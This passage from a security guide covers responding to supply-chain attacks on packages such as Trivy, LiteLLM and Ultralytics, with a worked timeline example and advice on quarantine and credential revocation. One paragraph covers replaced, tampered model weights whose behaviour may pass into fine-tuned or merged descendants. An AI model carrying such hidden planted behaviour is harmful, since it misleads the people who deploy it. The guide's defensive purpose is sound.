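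The publisher may also help users check their saved copies. After it was attacked, LiteLLM published SHA-256 hashes of older releases it had checked against its source code, so a team could confirm that the version in its snapshot was clean.

### When someone replaces an item

1. Stop new installs. Pause scheduled builds, deployments and update bots, and block the bad versions in the company's proxy.
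2. Save build logs, lockfiles and copies of affected disks before cleaning anything. Temporary build machines and old logs often disappear by themselves.
3. List every job, laptop and server that fetched the item, and when.
4. Disconnect the affected machines and rebuild them from clean sources.
5. Revoke every credential those machines could reach, working from a clean machine. Cancel the old credentials immediately, without waiting for the rebuilds, but don't put new ones on a machine that may still be infected.
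6. Purge the bad files from package managers' caches, the company's proxy, its mirrors and stored container layers.
7. Rebuild whatever the affected machines produced, including packages and images already sent to customers.
8. Resume installs with a version that someone has independently checked.

A replaced model needs extra work at the seventh step. Any model fine-tuned, merged or compressed from the bad weights may have inherited their behaviour, so the team should rebuild it from the original weights. Any data the bad model labelled is also suspect if it was later used to train another model.

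The last step is needed because the first "fixed" release may also be infected. In December 2024, attackers put malware into Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision. Its maintainers released version 8.3.42 as a fix without having found the source of the problem, and ReversingLabs reports that this version contained the same malicious code. The clean version, 8.3.43, came out later that day.

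### Why deleting the package isn't enough

Deleting a malicious package may not remove everything it installed. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Chalk package* (2025) tells users to consider the whole computer compromised and to replace its secrets from a different computer. After malicious releases of AsyncAPI's npm packages in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) advised users to clear their npm and Yarn caches and to search for a leftover file called `sync.js` in folders disguised as part of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

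The malicious Trivy program also installed a second program, `sysmon.py`, on developers' machines, which repeatedly checked a remote server for more code. Aqua Security tells users to find and remove it. Field Effect, a security company, recommends wiping and reinstalling any system that ran the malicious version. That is the better advice for a machine with valuable access, because a list of known files can't cover everything the machine may have received. On March 20, the remote address led only to a joke video, but by March 22 it was delivering a working program that the attacker kept changing.

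### Narrowing down 40 build jobs

Finding the affected machines starts with knowing when the bad release was available, and sources often give different periods. For Trivy's images on Docker Hub, the project's advisory gives two periods, of about 3 and 10 hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a single period of 79 hours, which also covers the tag `latest`. Aqua Security says it contained the March 19 attack at 20:38 UTC, but the malicious trivy-action tags remained available for nine more hours. It is safest to search the longest period that any credible source gives.

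Suppose a team ran 40 build jobs on March 24, 2026, the day of the LiteLLM attack. The bad releases appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined them at about 13:11. The team converts its log times to UTC and checks whether any part of each job ran between those times, because a job that started at 10:20 may have installed its packages at 10:45.

| When the job ran | Jobs | What the team finds | Exposed |
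|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before 10:39 | 21 | The bad releases didn't exist yet | 0 |
| At least partly between 10:39 and 13:11 | 11 | 6 used a hashed lockfile from March 20; 2 logs show an older version; 2 show version 1.82.8; 1 log is missing | 3 |
| Started after 13:11 | 8 | 7 logs show an older version; 1 job took 1.82.8 from a shared cache | 1 |

The team has cleared 36 jobs and treats the other four as infected, including the one without a log. For the six jobs with lockfiles, it reads the lockfile from the commit each job built, since the current one may be different.

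The two jobs that downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI started at 11:50 and 12:50. A team that relied on the "about 40 minutes" in LiteLLM's notice would have missed both, as well as the job that used the cache at 14:05. Anyone who ended their search at the time of the quarantine would also have missed the 14:05 job.

LiteLLM published scripts, written by users, that search build logs on GitHub and GitLab for the bad versions. They save time but need changes first:

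- They search the current day's jobs and stop at 12:44, which is 27 minutes before the quarantine.
- They skip any job whose log they can't download, so a missing log looks the same as a clean one.
- They search for the name followed by one hyphen or equals sign, as in `litellm-1.82.8`. The installer uv prints `litellm==1.82.8`, with two equals signs, which the scripts don't match.

Next, the team traces what the four jobs produced. One of them built a container image that the team deployed at 13:05. The malware in 1.82.8 runs whenever Python starts, so the team adds every server that used the image to the list.

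The team can now revoke only the credentials that these jobs and servers could reach. This saves little work if all 40 jobs share one powerful token. At least 33 of the Trivy project's workflows used the same token, according to BoostSecurity Labs, so a thief needed to get into only one of them. The team should replace every credential if that takes an afternoon and reading the logs would take two days.

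### Revoking credentials completely

The March attack on Trivy followed a theft in late February 2026, when attackers stole a token with wide access to the project's repositories. The project disclosed the theft on March 1 and spent a few days replacing its credentials, but it didn't cancel all the old ones at once. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, explains that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as the project created them.

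Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, removed the malicious releases of March 19, but the attacker published more malicious images on March 22 and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

Exactly how the attackers got back in is still uncertain. BoostSecurity Labs at first thought the project had probably never replaced the stolen token. Aqua Security later described the replacement as "not fully comprehensive", and Microsoft (2026) also attributes the attack to an earlier incident that the project hadn't fully repaired. Robert (2026) complains that Aqua Security hasn't revealed how many credentials it missed. He considers a partial replacement worse than none, because users believed for 18 days that the project was safe. He is right that the false assurance did harm, but his conclusion goes too far, since each cancelled token closes one way in.

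Ultralytics had a similar second attack two days after the clean release, when attackers published two more malicious versions with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI (2024) suggests that the token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Projects that adopt a safer way to publish should delete their old tokens the same day.

It is safest to cancel every old credential before creating new ones, even though some services will stop. The team should also look for keys and accounts the thief may have added, and for other secrets the thief could have reached with the stolen credentials. Then the team should try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works, and read the access logs back to the earliest time the theft could have happened.

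A stolen credential needs revoking even if nobody has misused it yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one group of attackers that sells stolen credentials or works with ransomware gangs, so someone other than the thief may use a credential weeks after the theft. Stolen emails and customer records can't be revoked, and the company may have to tell the people affected.

### What a registry can do

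Anyone logged in to PyPI can report a package with a button on its project page, introduced in PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). PyPI (2025) says it dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025. Automatic quarantine isn't always fast. By PyPI's figures, telnyx was quarantined 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, whereas LiteLLM was after 1 hour 12 minutes.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how quarantine removes a project from the index that installers use and prevents its owner from changing it, while letting an administrator restore it. By December 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. At that time, quarantine covered the whole project, so users of a safe older version also lost access and needed a snapshot, just as they would after a deletion.

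A quarantine can't remove copies from a company's caches or mirrors, stop malware that is already running, or cancel stolen passwords. It may not stop every download either, because an installer such as uv can download a file from its recorded URL without checking the index.

Advisories reach further, because scanners can compare them with a company's own lockfiles. The malicious LiteLLM releases are recorded as MAL-2026-2144 in a public collection of malicious packages, and OpenSSF's guide shows how to search that collection with OSV-Scanner. The scanner's usual check on GitHub reports only malware that a proposed change would add. It doesn't report a bad package that is already in the main branch, so the team also needs to scan the whole project regularly.

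Early advisories are often incomplete. Robert points out that Aqua Security's full technical analysis came 13 days after the March 19 attack. A team that closed its investigation in the first week should have searched its machines again when the analysis appeared.
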